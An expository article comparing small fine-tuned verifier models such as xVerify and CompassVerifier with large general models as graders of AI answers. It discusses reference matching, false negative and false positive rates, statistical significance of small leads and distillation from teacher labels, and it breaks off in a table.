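# Small Distilled Judge Models and Large General Models as Graders of AI Output

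## What a grading model does and how its accuracy is measured

A judge model, or grader, is a language model that reads another model's output and returns a verdict or a score. AI developers use judge models to mark benchmark answers and to supply the reward signal when they train new models. Some judges are general models prompted to grade. Others are specialised verifiers, which are usually much smaller, are fine-tuned on examples of graded answers, and decide only whether an answer is correct. A general model can be a thousand times larger than a verifier and cost much more to run, so it matters whether the small models grade as well. The answer depends on the grading task and on how grading quality is measured.

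### Why string matching gave way to model graders

If the answer to an exam question is 1/2, a model may write 1/2, 0.5, "one half", or a sentence ending in any of these. The oldest automatic grading method compares strings of characters, so it accepts only 1/2. Programmers can add rules to accept other forms. The open-source tool Math-Verify, for example, parses mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal, so it also accepts 0.5. Rules are not enough when the answer is in ordinary language. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that tools able to convert mathematical notation still struggle to match "one hundred" with "100".

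Evaluators usually guard against this by specifying the answer's format, such as a single word. The score then depends partly on whether the model follows that instruction. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a fence, where "aluminum" is marked correct but "The fence is made of aluminum." is not. It also reports that a model's score on one yes/no image benchmark fell from 88.4 to 0.0 when the prompt stopped requiring a single word or phrase.

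Multiple choice avoids the problem, since only one option can be right, but the options themselves can give away the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with ten options per question, it got 41% right, compared with 10% for guessing. A model under test doesn't necessarily exploit such cues, but the format makes them available. Chandak and colleagues favour letting the model answer freely and having a second language model compare its answer with the reference answer. They add that this became sound only recently, because older models were poor at the comparison.

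### Three grading jobs

People use "LLM as a judge" for at least three different jobs, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

- **Matching against a reference answer.** The judge receives the question, the response and an answer known to be correct, and decides whether the two answers agree. It does not have to be able to solve the question.
- **Judging correctness without a reference.** The judge receives only the question and the response. It has to solve the problem itself or find the flaw in someone else's solution.
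- **Rating quality.** The judge scores a response, or picks the better of two, on matters such as helpfulness or creativity, where there may be no single right answer.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, call the matching job objective judgement and the rating job subjective judgement.

Chandak and colleagues compared grading with and without a reference answer on MATH, a set of competition problems. They used Scott's π, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reference reached 0.97. Removing the reference lowered agreement far more than using a model almost 400 times smaller. MATH answers are short formulas, which are among the easiest answers to match against a reference.

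Matching a response to a reference answer can be harder than checking the response directly. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, checking for a cycle is simple, but deciding whether two differently drawn graphs are the same can be hard. Many tasks, such as translation and summarisation, also have no usable reference. Even exam questions provide fewer usable references than they appear to. When Chandak and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into free-form ones, they had to drop more than half because the questions no longer had a single answer without the options.

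A reference can also help with quality ratings. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that a strong reference response raised a 72-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 79.4% to 84.6%, and that weaker judges gained more. Without a reference, very small models can be strongly biased by the order of the responses. The two smallest of the 21 judges in *JudgeProfile* (2026), with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, preferred whichever response came second about 80% of the time.

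### Finding the answer, then deciding equivalence

Matching itself has two steps. Chen and colleagues write the whole job as a function of the question q, the response r and the reference answer a:

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

The inner function ε collects every candidate answer in the response and keeps the one that best fits the question as the final answer. The outer function ψ compares that answer with the reference and returns 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise.

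Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the response reads "two outcomes out of six, no, I missed one, so three out of six, which makes it one half." A grader has to find the final answer, ignoring the abandoned 2/6, and recognize that "one half" equals 1/2. A pattern-matching script can fail at either step, and finding the answer has become harder as models write out long reasoning in which they try values and then retract them. Formatting differences cause smaller problems at both steps. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) cites "The answer is X" versus "Answer: X" for finding the answer, and "2.00" versus "2$" for comparing it with the reference.

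The formal scheme of Chen and colleagues further divides ψ by type of answer. For mathematical expressions, it repairs small syntax errors, simplifies the algebra and aligns units before the comparison. Natural-language phrases pass if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and symbols are converted to a common encoding. An answer that mixes these types has to pass on all of them. A fine-tuned verifier reads the entire response and produces one verdict without carrying out these steps explicitly, so an observer often cannot tell which step went wrong.

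Equivalence also depends on the question. Liu and colleagues note that when a problem asks for an expression in simplified form, the judge should reject an unsimplified answer even though it is mathematically equal to the reference. When the reference lists several acceptable answers, the judge should accept any one of them. A judge given only the two answers will get such cases wrong.

Liu and colleagues also add a third verdict, "invalid", for flawed questions and for responses that are cut off, repeat endlessly or refuse to answer. About 7% of their test set has this label. A judge with only two verdicts has to count a cut-off response as a wrong answer, even though the two are different failures.

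### What "size" means

A model's size is its parameter count, the number of weights that training adjusts. A dense model uses all of its parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and routes each token through only a few of them, so its active parameter count is smaller than its total. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, is named for its 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones. It is about 660 times the size of a dense judge with 0.6 billion parameters by total count, and about 28 times the size by active count.

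Whether to use a model's active or total parameter count depends on the purpose. The active count largely determines the computation per token, while the total count largely determines how much memory the model occupies. The total seems to be the better guide to a model's factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that across 41 mixture-of-experts models the total count accounted for 67% of the variation in factual recall and the active count for 41%. *JudgeProfile* likewise sorts its judges by total parameters, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion.

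Developers of closed models seldom publish a parameter count, so outsiders estimate it from the model's behaviour, and the estimates are rough. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests how well a model continues passages from famous texts, and estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has 122 billion parameters. Li, working from recall of obscure facts, puts the same model at about 2.2 trillion, with a 90% interval from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. The two figures differ by a factor of 18, though they do not strictly contradict each other, since Nikolić treats the method as giving only a lower bound for closed models (111 billion for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). A result in which a small verifier equals GPT-4o therefore shows only that it equals a much larger model, not how many times larger that model is. The result also cannot separate the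 effect of size from that of better training data.

### Distillation and the limits of a teacher's labels

Most small judges are trained by distillation, in which a larger model (the teacher) grades many answers and the small model (the student) trains on the results. In the simplest form, the student learns only from the teacher's verdicts. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had the general model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 label about a million responses as correct or incorrect, then trained an encoder classifier on those labels. An encoder classifier reads a whole text at once and outputs a probability without generating any text. A generative student can learn in the same way to give a direct verdict in one or a few tokens.

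In the other form, the training examples include the teacher's written explanation before the verdict, and the student learns to produce both. Grading takes longer because the student has to generate the explanation, but the training data includes the reasons an answer failed. Lee, Park and colleagues built a verifier of this kind on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It writes an explanation and then a rating of 0 or 1. They took labels from several teachers so that no single teacher's bias would dominate. The test set had 1,566 items, all checked by people and chosen to include many disputed cases. Training raised the verifier's accuracy on these items from 56.1% to 85.0%, compared with 90.2% for GPT-5.5.

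Checking a teacher's labels against human ones matters because many tests of judges treat the teacher's labels as the truth. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measure accuracy against Nemotron's labels, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time in a sample of 3,212 annotations. If the human labels are right, a student that copied all of the teacher's answers, including its mistakes, would score 100% on the test while being right 97.5% of the time, and a flawless judge would score only 97.5%. A judge that matches the teacher on 98.5% of answers could have a true accuracy anywhere from 96% to 99%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report no substantial bias from using synthetic labels. A ten-point gap between two judges is too large for label errors to explain, but a one-point gap could be due to them, especially if one of the judges learned from the teacher that labelled the test.

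The choice of test items can also skew the result. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that its verifier agreed with Gemini-2.0-Flash on 78.7% of a sample of answers, compared with 22.2% for a rule-based checker. The sample contained only answers that Gemini had marked correct, so a program that accepted every answer would have scored 100%. The figures show how often each checker rejects good answers, but not how often it accepts bad ones.

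Human labels remove the dependence on a teacher model, but they are expensive, so samples stay small. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, at least two annotators labelled each of 300 answers, and the judge matched the human labels on 92.67% of them. With 300 answers, chance can move that figure by about three percentage points either way.

### Error rates and the score a judge reports

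Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It lumps together two kinds of mistake, which have separate rates:

- the **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects;
- the **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

Many papers also give an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which drops if either is low. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, or 1 − FNR. Both accuracy and F1 can be misleading when the test set is imbalanced. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 94.7%, even though its false positive rate is 100%.

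What a benchmark publishes is the share of answers that the judge accepted. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how this figure departs from the truth. If a share p of the answers is really correct, the judge accepts most of those and, by mistake, a few of the rest:

reported score = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, so p = 0.60, and two judges grade it.

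| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 10% | 2% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 10% |
| Correct answers accepted (of 600) | 540 | 588 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 400) | 8 | 40 |
| **Reported score** | **54.8%** | **62.8%** |
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| F1 | 94.1% | 95.8% |

The two judges have nearly the same accuracy, yet their reported scores for the same 1,000 answers differ by eight points. The direction of a judge's error also depends on p. A judge overstates the score when p is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and understates it when p is above. This threshold is 83% for judge B and 17% for judge A, so judge A understates the score of almost any model worth testing.

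As long as one judge grades every model with the same error rates, the ranking survives. Both judges here shrink true differences by the same factor, 1 − FNR − FPR = 0.88, so a ten-point lead shows up as 8.8 points. Trouble starts when scores from different judges meet in one table. Judge A would give 63.6% to a model whose true score is 70%, and judge B gives 62.8% to the model at 60%, so a ten-point lead all but vanishes. (Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the formula backwards and recover p.)

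A judge's error rates can also change with the model being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) computed Youden's J, which is 1 − FNR − FPR, separately for two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.53 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on those of Gemma 3 12B. On the mathematics questions, the two models were 0.3 points apart, but the raw verdicts of another judge, Mistral Large, put the weaker one 4.6 points ahead.

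A grader's errors can also largely cancel out. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of rare knowledge, GPT-5.6-Sol sorted the answers of four models into three classes and agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of them. It overestimated every model's share of complete answers, by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, but its ranking of the models matched the human one. The overestimate was largest for GPT-5.6-Sol's own answers, though four models are too few to conclude much from this.

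## The xVerify experiment with fourteen model sizes

The most direct way to measure the effect of size is to give models of different sizes the same training and the same test. In 2025, Chen and colleagues did this by fine-tuning 14 open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the same 43,204 graded answers. They called the resulting verifiers xVerify. All 14 scored above 95% accuracy on both test sets, and even the smallest came within a percentage point of GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in May 2024.

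### The VAR dataset

Chen and colleagues collected the graded answers in a dataset called VAR. It contains responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 benchmarks, in English and Chinese. The questions are of four types: multiple choice, mathematics, short answer (such as a name or a date) and classification, where the answer comes from a fixed list such as "positive" or "negative". The models answered under eight prompts. Some prompts included five worked examples, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some required a closing sentence that begins "The answer is". The final answers therefore take many more forms than a single prompt would have produced.

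GPT-4o labelled the responses in two rounds, using a different prompt each time and writing out its reasoning before each verdict. Human annotators also labelled every item in the two test sets. Six did most of this work, and two others reviewed the hard cases. Under their written rules, if a response names one option but gives the text of another, the text counts. A response is incorrect if it keeps changing its answer without settling, or if it is unrelated to the question but happens to contain the right answer.

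The test set has 6,122 items from the same 17 benchmarks and 15 models as the training data. The generalization set has 6,468 items from the other seven benchmarks and adds four models that are absent from the training data. It is only mildly out-of-distribution, because the four new models wrote 19% of its responses and the question types and prompts are the same as in training. One of the seven benchmarks, MMLU-Redux, is also a corrected selection of questions from MMLU, which is in the training data. Chen and colleagues designed xVerify for models that write out long reasoning, but such models wrote less than 30% of the responses in each of the training and generalization sets.

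### Training on equivalent forms

To teach the verifiers that one answer can take many forms, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to mathematics problems. Their prompt included an example with the reference answer 2700 rewritten in forms such as "2700.0", "2.7×10^3" and "Two thousand seven hundred". GPT-4o also rewrote the final sentences of responses in the same way. For multiple-choice questions, the dataset includes versions with different option labels, such as Roman numerals instead of letters.

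Chen and colleagues trained the models with a single pass through the data using QLoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights in compressed form and trains only small matrices added to them. This light training raised accuracy on the generalization set from 56.1% to 95.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 80.6% to 96.4% for Gemma 2 9B, narrowing the gap between them from 24.5 points to 0.8. On this task, training on 43,000 examples can give a small model most of the advantage a larger model has as a judge.

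### Accuracy by size

The 14 models come from five families, so comparing all of them mixes the effect of size with differences in how their developers trained them. Comparing only the six Qwen2.5 models reduces this problem. The table shows these six and GPT-4o, which graded the same items once with a direct verdict and once with a reasoned verdict.

| Judge | Test set, accuracy | Generalization set, accuracy | Multiple choice (generalization), accuracy | Mathematics (generalization), accuracy | Mathematics (generalization), F1 |
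|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B | 96.85% | 95.53% | 96.10% | 91.94% | 80.00% |
| xVerify 1.5B | 97.17% | 96.03% | 96.38% | 93.12% | 83.58% |
| xVerify 3B | 97.27% | 96.23% | 95.71% | 94.15% | 86.20% |
| xVerify 7B | 97.50% | 96.37% | 95.66% | 94.87% | 87.86% |
| xVerify 14B | 97.16% | 96.65% | 95.60% | 95.74% | 90.20% |
| xVerify 32B | 97.40% | 96.60% | 95.71% | 95.59% | 90.09% |
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 96.39% | 96.18% | 95.38% | 94.76% | 87.91% |
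| GPT-4o, reasoned verdict | 96.95% | 95.92% | 94.88% | 94.71% | 88.34% |

Increasing model size 64-fold, from 0.5B to 32B parameters, raised accuracy by about half a percentage point on the test set and one point on the generalization set. Nearly all of this gain came from mathematics. Size didn't help on multiple-choice questions, where the 0.5B model did slightly better than the 32B model. It also made little difference on short-answer and classification questions, where every verifier scored between 97.0% and 98.7%.

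### Mathematics, where size matters

On the mathematics items of the generalization set, F1 rose from 80.0 for the 0.5B model to about 90 for the 14B and 32B models, with GPT-4o near 88. Accuracy rose much less, from 91.9% to about 95.7%. The two measures differ because only about a fifth of these responses are correct, and F1 doesn't count the wrong answers that a judge correctly rejects. In the test set, over 40% of the mathematics responses are correct, which is why the 14B model's F1 on mathematics is 5.5 points higher there while its accuracy is only half a point higher.

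Accuracy and F1 together reveal which mistakes the small model made. If T is the number of correct answers that a judge accepts and E is its total number of errors, then

F1 = 2T/(2T + E)

On the 1,948 mathematics items, the 0.5B model made 157 errors, and its F1 of 80.0 implies that it accepted 314 correct answers. The 14B model made 83 errors and accepted 382 correct answers. The smaller model therefore made 74 more errors, rejecting 68 more correct answers and accepting only six more wrong ones.

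The small verifier was therefore about as good as the larger one at rejecting wrong answers, but much worse at recognizing right ones. The combined results of all the graders imply that between 391 and 419 answers were correct, so the 0.5B model rejected 20% to 25% of the correct answers and the 14B model 2% to 9%. A likely reason is that the small model failed to recognize equivalent expressions in difficult notation, though Chen and colleagues do not break the errors down this way.

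This kind of error distorts the reported score most when the model being graded is good. If a model answered 80% of such problems correctly and the judges' error rates stayed the same, the formula for reported scores would give it about 76% with the 14B verifier and about 63% with the 0.5B verifier.

By contrast, GPT-4o with written reasoning accepted 19 more correct mathematics answers and 20 more wrong ones, so it became more lenient but no more accurate.

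Factors other than size also help with mathematics. The verifier built on Gemma 2 27B reached an F1 of 85.6, slightly below the 3B verifier built on Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 models may have started with more mathematical training.

### Does a 3B model surpass GPT-4o?

Chen and colleagues write that their 3B verifier surpasses GPT-4o in overall performance. On the 6,468-item generalization set, the verifier was correct on 6,224 items (96.23%) and GPT-4o's direct verdicts were correct on 6,221 (96.18%), a difference of three items.

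The standard error indicates how far a score typically moves by chance when the test questions are a random sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. For a share p measured on n independent items,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.962 and n = 6,468, the standard error of a score is 0.24 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 0.34 points. Two judges this accurate would have to differ by about 0.66 points, or 43 items, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The 3B model's lead of 0.05 points is well below that threshold.

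This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests. When both judges grade the same items, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which removes the variation that comes from some items being easy for both. This comparison uses only the items that one judge got right and the other got wrong. Chen and colleagues do not report how many such items there were, but the number makes no difference here. In the case most favourable to the 3B model, the judges would have disagreed on only three items, with the 3B model right on all three. That would favour the 3B model only as strongly as three heads in a row suggest that a coin is biased.

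The claim has better support on the test set, where the 3B model leads GPT-4o's direct verdicts by 54 items (0.88 points, or 2.8 standard errors). Its lead over GPT-4o's reasoned verdicts is 20 items, or 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The test set also resembles the verifier's training data more closely.

Even 2.8 standard errors is probably too high, because the items are not independent. VAR contains many responses to each question. Ten problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest supply 186 items of the test set, and all 1,948 mathematics items of the generalization set come from at most 283 questions. A judge that fails to recognize one form of a reference answer may get a whole group of items wrong. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating items that share a question as a group. Miller found that clustering made the standard error 1.88 times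 larger on MGSM, a benchmark that repeats 250 questions in ten languages, and three times larger on DROP, where many questions share a passage of text. If the MGSM factor applied to the test set, the 3B model's lead would shrink from 2.8 standard errors to 1.5.

Evaluation reports seldom make such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Random sampling of a model's output also adds noise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, reports that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

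The same check applies to other small leads. The 0.6-billion-parameter verifier of Lee, Park and colleagues scored 85.0% on its 1,566 test items, compared with 84.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Its lead is about half a standard error over Haiku and about 1.7 standard errors over GPT-5.4-mini. The data support rough equality with the general models for both this verifier and the 3B xVerify model, which is already a notable result for xVerify.

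### The plateau above 7 billion parameters

On the test set, the 7B model is the most accurate, at 97.50%, and the seven larger verifiers score between 97.16% and 97.40%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger models overfit, learning peculiarities of the training data that do not help with new items.

The paper's own generalization results are evidence against overfitting in the larger verifiers. A model that has overfitted should lose more accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, but the larger verifiers lost less. From the test set to the generalization set, the 0.5B model dropped by 1.3 points, the 32B model by 0.8 and the 14B Qwen model by 0.5. The 14B model had the lowest test-set score of any verifier above 7B but the highest score of all on the generalization set.

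Chen and colleagues did see what looks like overfitting in a separate experiment, where they trained all of a model's weights instead of using QLoRA. Accuracy on the generalization set was 93.0% for the 0.5B model and 93.4% for a 3B Llama model, 2.5 and 2.9 points lower than with QLoRA. But both models are small, and the comparison was between training methods.

Chance is a simpler explanation for the dip above 7B. The largest gap, from 97.50% to 97.16%, is 21 items, or 1.2 standard errors. Scores may be flat across sizes because of the labels. When a judge agrees with the annotators on 97.5% of items, a sizeable share of the rest may have wrong labels or answers on which people could reasonably disagree. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) checked 80 cases in which its judge disagreed with the labels in four other test sets, and attributed 53 of them to annotation problems or ambiguity.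 If a similar share of the disagreements on VAR have these causes, no judge of any size could score much higher on it.

A plateau can also mean that a test is too easy to distinguish good judges. When Chen and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and gave the verifier only the response and the reference answer, accuracy on the generalization set fell by just 0.2 points for the 0.5B model and 0.5 points for the 3B Llama verifier. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that VAR has few items on which the question decides the verdict. Zhao and his co-authors point out that 1 + 3.14 is a wrong answer to a problem that calls for the exact value 1 + π but can be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded number. A test with more cases like this might separate the model sizes more clearly.

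### Labels from the model under comparison

GPT-4o was both a source of xVerify's training labels and the main model it was compared with in the test. People labelled both test sets, so copying GPT-4o's mistakes did not raise xVerify's score. The annotators' form showed the question, the response, the correct answer and the range of possible answers, but not GPT-4o's verdict.

A student can do better than its teacher under these conditions. GPT-4o labelled the data twice with different prompts, which exposes some of its random mistakes, and human checks could correct others. A student trained on thousands of examples also tends to average out random errors. But it will copy the teacher's consistent errors, which may partly explain why the larger verifiers score so close to GPT-4o.

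Training also exposes a verifier to one dataset's conventions. GPT-4o had instructions to accept a response that clearly indicated either the label or the text of the correct option, but none for cases where the two conflict. The annotators had a rule for those cases. A verifier trained on 12,322 graded multiple-choice answers can learn such conventions from the examples if the grades follow them. This could be why even the 0.5B model beat GPT-4o on multiple choice. A more detailed prompt might have removed that lead.

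### Why judges trained on quality scores did badly

Chen and colleagues also tested several older judge models, and most did very badly. The figures below are accuracies on the generalization set, where about half of all responses are correct and random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 7B | 19.1% |
| JudgeLM | 7B | 46.4% |
| JudgeLM | 13B | 65.6% |
| JudgeLM | 33B | 46.0% |
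| Auto-J | 13B | 71.4% |
| Prometheus 2 | 7B | 74.4% |
| Prometheus 2 | 8x7B | 71.7% |
| CompassJudger-1 | 14B | 51.2% |
| CompassJudger-1 | 32B | 92.0% |

These are specialised judges too, and some are more than 60 times the size of the smallest xVerify model, but they were trained for a different job. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that its models, trained on GPT-4's judgements of open-ended answers, reached over 90% agreement with GPT-4 on that task. The *Prometheus 2* (2024) models learned to score single responses and rank pairs, using more than 1,000 different quality criteria. A verifier has to reject a response with a wrong final number, even if the response is fluent and organised well enough that it can deserve a fair score for quality.

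The set-up made grading harder for JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus 2. Chen and colleagues asked JudgeLM for a score from 1 to 10, and gave the same prompt to PandaLM, which was trained to choose the better of two responses. The prompt for Prometheus 2 included the reference answer, but its scoring criterion was whether the response showed logical and effective reasoning, not whether the answer was correct. Some of the failures are too extreme to be errors of judgement alone. JudgeLM 7B was right on 15.4% of the mathematics items, while a program that rejected every answer would have scored about 79%. Results this far below guessing suggest that the model's output often did not fit the format the test required.

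*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same weakness after testing four such judges on each other's data. JudgeLM 7B chose the better of two answers 82.4% of the time on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. When it scored single answers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4 and 0.86 for the first version of Prometheus, which was trained for that task. Prometheus scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test of paired answers, and 54.2% when allowed to score each answer separately. Two of the judges kept to their usual output format even when the prompt told them to explain before deciding. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned these models into classifiers for a single task.

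Their results also suggest one reason such judges accept wrong answers. On pairs where the worse answer was more fluent or more detailed, JudgeLM 7B picked the better one 23% to 47% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. A judge with this bias will tend to pass a wrong solution if it is well written.

JudgeLM did not improve with size, as its 33B version did worse than its 13B version. Size may have helped CompassJudger-1, which was trained for a wider range of judging tasks. It received the same prompt as xVerify, and only its 32B version followed the prompt well. Chen and colleagues attribute this more to the underlying general model than to the judge training. Large models seem more likely to keep their ability to follow new instructions through fine-tuning, although one family of judges is weak evidence for this.

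xVerify is itself a classifier for a single task, so its accuracy on VAR need not carry over to other data. On the four test sets that Zhao and colleagues used, the 8B xVerify model averaged 84.0%, while GPT-5.4-Mini, a small commercial model of 2026, averaged 91.0% with no training on graded answers. The rough equality with a general model that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 held for GPT-4o, on data much like the verifier's own training set.

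## CompassVerifier and the effect of letting general models reason

VAR has few items that separate good judges from very good ones. Also in 2025, Liu and colleagues built a harder test, VerifierBench, from responses on which other judge models disagreed. They also trained CompassVerifier, a set of three specialised verifiers with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When every judge had to give its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, even the 3B verifier was more accurate than GPT-4.1, a general model that OpenAI released that April. A second team later repeated the test but let the general models reason in writing before judging. Each of the three general models tested both ways closed at least 70% of its gap to CompassVerifier.

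### Building a test from disputed verdicts

Liu and colleagues started with 1,325,293 responses by 53 language models to questions from 16 benchmarks. The questions cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and general reasoning. Three steps reduced this collection to a training pool and a test set:

1. Three general models, Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, gave direct verdicts on the responses. If all three agreed, Liu and colleagues dropped the response as too easy. For three mathematics benchmarks, the rule-based tool Math-Verify also had a vote.
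2. DeepSeek-V3 graded the remaining responses several times, under different prompts and with written reasoning. If its verdicts agreed, the response went into the training pool with that verdict as its label.
3. People labelled about 5,000 of the responses on which DeepSeek-V3 had contradicted itself. The test set comes mainly from these.

Before the third step, Liu and colleagues removed duplicates, proofs, open-ended questions and questions with incomplete reference answers. The annotators marked most of the disputed responses as incorrect, so Liu and colleagues removed some similar ones to balance the set. The final test has 2,817 items (0.2% of the original collection), of which 1,092 are correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid.

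In one such dispute, the task is to sort 17 words alphabetically. The response puts "octennial" before "ocean" but otherwise gets the order right, so a judge that skims the list will accept it.

Models can agree and still be wrong. If all three Qwen2.5 models made the same mistake, the filter usually discarded the response as easy, so the test under-represents the mistakes they share. If DeepSeek-V3 made the same mistake under every prompt, its wrong judgment became a training label.

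### Three additions to the training data

The training pool supplied 54,420 examples. Liu and colleagues added 24,294 more based on common grading errors. The annotators had written a reason for each verdict, and the team grouped these reasons into more than 30 patterns. In one pattern, the response names the right option but then gives the text of another, so it is incorrect. In another, the response starts with a wrong answer and later corrects it, so it is correct. DeepSeek-V3 wrote new examples from templates based on the patterns.

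CompassVerifier learns to recognize equivalent formulas from another 18,118 examples. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each reference answer in one to three other forms, for instance by rationalizing a denominator or turning a fraction into a decimal. A computer algebra program checked that the forms were equal, and experts reviewed a sample.

The third addition varies the format of the examples. Liu and colleagues reworded the grading instructions for more than 20 types of task. They also altered responses from reasoning models, cutting out part of the reasoning or changing the tags around it while keeping the verdict the same. They wanted a verifier that does not depend on one prompt or one style of response.

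Liu and colleagues then trained all the weights of three Qwen2.5 models in a single pass through the data. Their diagram of the training process shows that the examples included both reasoned and direct verdicts, but in the test CompassVerifier gave only direct ones. Many of its training labels came from DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning, so it had learned to give, without writing out any reasoning, verdicts that DeepSeek-V3 had reached step by step.

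Training the 7B verifier with parts of the method left out, called an ablation, shows how much the first two additions helped.

| Training of the 7B model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| Basic training data | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| With error patterns | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| With equivalent formulas | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| With both | 87.5% | 83.4% |

The basic data account for 26.1 of the 29.6 points gained. The effects of the two additions overlap, since they add 2.4 and 2.7 points separately but only 3.5 together, although Liu and colleagues call them synergistic. Some of that gain may also come from having more examples, because the ablation has no run with an equal number of extra ordinary ones. The ablation also does not isolate the effect of varying the format.

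### Accuracy with direct verdicts

In the main test, the general models and CompassVerifier received the same prompt, with an instruction to return only a letter for correct, incorrect or invalid. Liu and colleagues counted invalid responses as incorrect in the scores below. The average weights the four subject areas equally. The error rates in the last two columns are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

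| Judge | Mathematics | General reasoning | Knowledge | Science | Average accuracy | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier 3B | 76.3% | 88.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 17% | 14% |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 79.4% | 89.9% | 92.8% | 87.9% | 87.5% | 13% | 13% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 10% | 10% |
| xVerify 8B | 64.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% | 88.7% | 80.8% | 38% | 11% |
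| GPT-4.1 | 66.6% | 85.4% | 84.0% | 88.4% | 81.1% | 40% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | 78.7% | 79.8% | 83.2% | 76.4% | 51% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 81.5% | 80.6% | 84.7% | 79.1% | 32% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.0% | 61.4% | 70.0% | 77.9% | 66.6% | 52% | 27% |

Qwen2.5-72B did only slightly better than a program that rejected every response, which would be right on 61% of the items. Mathematics was the hardest area for every judge and the area where CompassVerifier had its largest lead over GPT-4.1.

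GPT-4.1 accepted fewer wrong answers than any of the CompassVerifier models, but it rejected 40% of the correct ones. Liu and colleagues suspected that language model judges might be prone to false positives, because most of the disputed responses turned out to be incorrect. But when the OpenAI models gave direct verdicts, their errors were mostly false negatives, probably because a judge that has to answer at once cannot work out whether two different-looking expressions are equal, and so rejects the unfamiliar one.

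### Formulas, sequences and answers with several parts

The average hides large differences between types of answer. Each cell below gives accuracy, then F1.

| Judge | Multiple choice | Several sub-answers | Sequences | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier 3B | 95.7 / 96.6 | 80.8 / 69.3 | 87.6 / 52.5 | 68.8 / 57.4 |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 95.6 / 96.6 | 85.1 / 75.0 | 90.2 / 67.1 | 71.1 / 61.2 |
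| CompassVerifier 32B | 96.2 / 97.0 | 93.6 / 89.2 | 93.2 / 74.6 | 79.9 / 71.4 |
| xVerify 0.5B | 95.7 / 96.6 | 66.9 / 25.6 | 85.5 / 35.0 | 60.8 / 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.4 / 91.0 | 68.3 / 44.7 | 88.3 / 43.3 | 68.6 / 22.9 |
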